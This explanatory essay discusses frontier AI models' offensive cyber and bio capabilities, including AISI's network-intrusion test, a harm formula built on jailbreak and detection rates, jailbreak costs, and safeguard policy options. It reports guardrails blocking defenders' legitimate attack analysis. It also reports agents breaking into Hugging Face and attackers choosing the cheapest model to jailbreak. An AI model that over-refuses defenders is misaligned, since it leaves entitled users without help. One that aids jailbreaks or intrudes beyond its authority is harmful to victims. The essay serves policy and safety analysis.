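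Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real network would be. It had automated security software but no staff watching for intruders. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside.

But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that many real networks have weaker protection than this one. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He also said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better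 supporting software, a bigger budget or a person guiding the model could improve on them.

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. AISI's researchers said their findings supported the rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

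An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reported more limited success. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two results may differ because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy had strong protections, but some of its Windows defences were turned off and nobody was monitoring it, so a stricter evaluator might not call it hardened.

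The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is thinner. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with such weapons, but that it had not crossed the company's higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. These judgements are compatible with the randomised trial of beginners, which used older models. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and nobody can check its conclusions by letting the model complete the task, as AISI did with Astra.

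### A simple model of the harm

AISI listed what still separates a result like Zero Energy from a real attack, in a passage quoted by Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An attacker has to deal with safeguards and monitoring, get into the victim's network, and avoid or outpace the people defending it. These obstacles can go into a formula:

yearly harm = attempts × chance of a working jailbreak × chance of escaping detection × added chance of success × damage

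Each chance applies to attackers who got past the previous obstacle. Escaping detection means neither the developer nor the victim notices in time to stop the attack. The added chance of success is the model's uplift. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Term | Today's model | A more dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a working jailbreak | 0.1 | 0.1 |
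| Chance of escaping detection | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added chance of success | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Damage from each success | 100 units | 10,000 units |
| Expected harm | 1 unit | 1,000 units |

In the second column, the safeguards work as well as before, but the expected harm is 1,000 times as great. To bring it back to 1 unit, the developer would have to make the safeguards 1,000 times better, so that they let through only one attacker in 100,000 instead of the current one in 100 (0.1 × 0.1). If the developer improved jailbreak resistance and detection equally, an attacker's chance of getting past each would have to fall from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 316.

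AISI's experts needed roughly 40 times as long to jailbreak one model as its predecessor, but that increase looks modest by comparison. Even if the chance of a working jailbreak also fell 40-fold, which it may not have, the expected harm would still be 25 units.

The most dangerous attackers are also easy to miss in averages. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 are highly skilled, each with a 90% chance of finding a jailbreak, a 90% chance of escaping detection and a 1% added chance of success. In the first column, those ten would account for about 8 units of harm, even though the averages across all 1,000 attackers could still match the table. A safeguard that stops 99 in 100 hobbyists can look excellent on average but do little to reduce the total harm.

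### Which terms anyone has measured

Jailbreak resistance has the best evidence, although testers' hours and dollars don't translate directly into a real criminal's chance of success.

The number of attempts appears to be rising in cybersecurity. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The count isn't limited to attacks using jailbroken models, and some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. But lower costs give attackers a reason to try more often. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts on networks like Zero Energy. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely that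 it will fundamentally change their goals.

There is much less evidence about detection, and Zero Energy had no defenders to hide from. Irregular tested evasion separately and found almost no change, with a success rate of 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. On tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, the rate rose from 85% to 100%. If that pattern holds, models are getting better at breaking in faster than at avoiding detection, and monitoring is more useful than a break-in test alone would suggest.

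Zero Energy clearly suggests that the added chance of success has grown, but not by what factor. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing and GPT-6.2 Astra solved twelve out of twelve, and an increase from zero can't be expressed as a multiple. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who may already have good tools.

Estimates of the damage are mostly forecasts. IBTimes UK reported that the NCSC thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. For biological attacks, even the order of magnitude is a guess, so the hundredfold increase in the table could be far too high or far too low.

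### Why biology differs from hacking

The formula treats a unit of harm from hacking the same as a unit of harm from a disease, but in practice defenders have more ways to reduce harm from hacking.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Do defenders gain from the same capability? | Yes, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it | Partly, through faster research on vaccines and treatments |
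| Can people reverse the damage? | They can restore systems from backups but can't recall stolen data | They can treat some victims, but deaths are permanent |
| Is one success enough for a catastrophe? | Usually not, unless the attack spreads by itself or hits critical infrastructure | It could be, if the disease is contagious |
| Does a patch help afterwards? | Yes, wherever somebody installs it | A vaccine can help, but takes months at best |

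Frontier AI can help defenders. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that two pilot schemes using it had helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in British government systems. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the maker can send every customer a fix within days. People's immune systems can't be updated that quickly. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, first reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

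The other advantage in cybersecurity is that people can work around a broken computer system and later rebuild it. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions took services offline, but IBTimes UK reported that regular benefit and pension payments continued as normal. A contagious disease, by contrast, keeps doing damage after the attacker has stopped.

These advantages depend on how quickly defenders act. An organisation that takes three days to install a fix leaves enough time for four consecutive runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed. In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, predicted in The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* that AI would reveal more weaknesses than people could deal with. He expected the country to end up far better protected, but only after "quite a painful correction" for organisations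 that couldn't use AI to defend themselves.

Cyberattacks and biological attacks overlap in how much harm they can do. Hackers who shut down a hospital or a power grid can kill people, and some biological agents don't spread from person to person. But people can usually learn from a cyberattack and do better next time, so tolerating some jailbreaks is easier to defend in cybersecurity. A developer that took the same approach to biology might discover that its safeguards were inadequate only after an epidemic.

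### Why the weakest safeguards matter most

Attackers can choose whichever capable model is cheapest to jailbreak. Suppose five models are capable enough for an attack. Four cost $20,000 each to jailbreak, and the fifth costs $200. If the four careful developers double the cost of jailbreaking their models, the average price nearly doubles, from about $16,000 to $32,000. But the attacker still pays $200, and only the fifth developer can raise that price.

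This reasoning applies only to models capable of carrying out the attack. If one company's model is far ahead of the rest, its safeguards determine how hard it is to launch the attacks that only it can carry out. We don't yet know whether this applies to Zero Energy, because AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models and plans to test other companies' models later.

Any such lead is also temporary. Haigh cited a lag of four to six months for open-weight models and expected them to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so a lag of that length would end between January and March 2027. AISI measured a wider gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the delay that a leading developer's safeguards can provide has been shrinking.

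However, an attacker who switches to open-weight models may need expensive hardware to run the best ones, and may have to settle for a less capable model. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, noted in September 2026 that most documented criminal use had so far involved closed models. Open-weight misuse is harder to detect, so the documented cases probably undercount it. RUSI wants police and policymakers to clarify how the UK's investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely.

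Defenders also switch models when safeguards block them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyse the attack. They ran into the guardrails on American frontier models, so they used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The safeguards delayed the victim, and an attacker could have downloaded the same Chinese model.

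### Keep selling, and make jailbreaks expensive

OpenAI and Anthropic have followed this approach with their public models, though they reserve some capabilities for vetted customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the Critical rating, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber activity. The company says the model resists jailbreaks better than its predecessors and refuses more requests from users flagged as high risk.

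The best argument for broad release is that nearly all users have ordinary purposes, and most would-be attackers give up when a jailbreak takes skill and time. A developer that hosts its own model can also watch for misuse and respond, which it couldn't do if the same people moved to open-weight models. In cybersecurity, broad release also gets the model to defenders whom no vetting programme would reach.

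The price of a jailbreak is a weak deterrent to an attacker with many targets. Spread over 100 networks, FAR.AI's minimum of about $14,200 for the strongest models comes to $142 each, less than the cost of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run. If the developer notices and stops the attacker after five networks, the jailbreak has cost $2,840 for each. Raising the price therefore deters mass attacks mainly when the developer also detects them quickly. A biological attacker, who needs to succeed only once, may find even a very high price worth paying.

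### Give the strongest version to vetted users

Both companies are also more restrictive with their least guarded models. Anthropic created Project Glasswing to give some of the world's largest technology companies a head start on fixing the flaws its Mythos model could find, and OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber the same month. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* described both in April 2026.

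A head start helps most when the vetted company makes software that others depend on. If an operating system's maker fixes a flaw, millions of customers who never qualified for the programme can install the fix. It helps less when a firm's weaknesses are its own settings, old equipment or careless passwords, which no outside company will fix. Vetted access therefore tends to help the organisations with the strongest defences first. Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, warned in the same month that criminals would target companies of every size because "attackers go where defences are weakest".

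The case for vetting is stronger in biology, because far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens than need help with code. But restricting a tool achieves less if somebody can rebuild it. With this weakness in mind, AISI tested in October 2026 whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. A government that restricts a specialised biology model may also have to worry about what general-purpose models can build.

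### Leave the dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues favour filtering biological threats out of training data as one layer of protection among several, particularly for open-weight models. AISI tested this kind of filtering on open-weight models that predict or design proteins, and found that it weakened the targeted abilities without doing much harm to the rest. But the filtering was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", so someone with the right data and skill might be able to restore those abilities by training the finished model further.

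Filtering is therefore most useful against people who lack such data or skill. It also deprives legitimate scientists of some of the help they want, and it is still poorly suited to cybersecurity.

### Wait until safeguards meet a standard

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told developers, "If you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system," ITPro reported. OpenAI applied a version of this rule in August 2026, when it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its strengthened security controls. However, OpenAI set those controls itself, and they were mainly about containing and monitoring the model.

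If one failure could kill thousands of people, it makes sense to require evidence of safety before release rather than learn from failures afterwards. A common standard would also bind the developer with the weakest safeguards, which its competitors can't do by being careful themselves. Careful companies would then no longer have to fear that a rival will gain by cutting corners.

It is hard to decide which safeguards are adequate. In the illustrative model, safeguards on the more dangerous system must stop all but one attacker in 100,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 independent attacks, all unsuccessful, to show this with 95% confidence. If jailbreak resistance and detection failed independently, testers could check each against a limit of 1 in 316, which would take about 950 unsuccessful attacks per safeguard. But safeguards often fail together, so these smaller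 tests would not show that the combined system meets the limit of 1 in 100,000. A workable standard would probably have to require something testers can measure, such as a minimum number of expert hours without a universal jailbreak, with its link to expected harm left to judgement.

Waiting also has drawbacks, since defenders can't use the model in the meantime and open-weight developers in other countries may catch up before the standard is met. A standard also needs someone to enforce it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, pointed out that the announcement accompanying Narayan's speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

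### Strengthen everyone else's defences

The NCSC focuses mainly on what potential victims can do. Haigh advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours, watch continuously for intruders, keep tested backups and remove old systems that nobody can patch. He also suggested treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

These measures work against every attacker, including one with an open-weight model that no developer can monitor. They also reduce the damage term in the formula, which chatbot safeguards don't affect. They therefore complement every other option in cybersecurity. Restrictions on the best models may delay attackers by a few months, but the delay helps only if somebody uses it to fix security flaws.

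Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new and that the tools and standards already existed. An organisation that has ignored it for ten years may need money or staff more than another warning. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set tougher rules for essential services and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run is shorter than that, so an attacker could be inside a second network before the first victim has to report the attack.

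The NCSC has also proposed a national "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents look for weaknesses in systems while others defend them in real time. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the flaws the scheme found. Rik Ferguson of the security firm Forescout supported the idea but warned that in a hospital or a power plant, the wrong automated response could be as disruptive as the attack.

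Similar defences exist against biological attacks, such as monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They would also work whichever model an attacker had jailbroken. But governments need years to build them, much longer than a hospital needs to install a software update.
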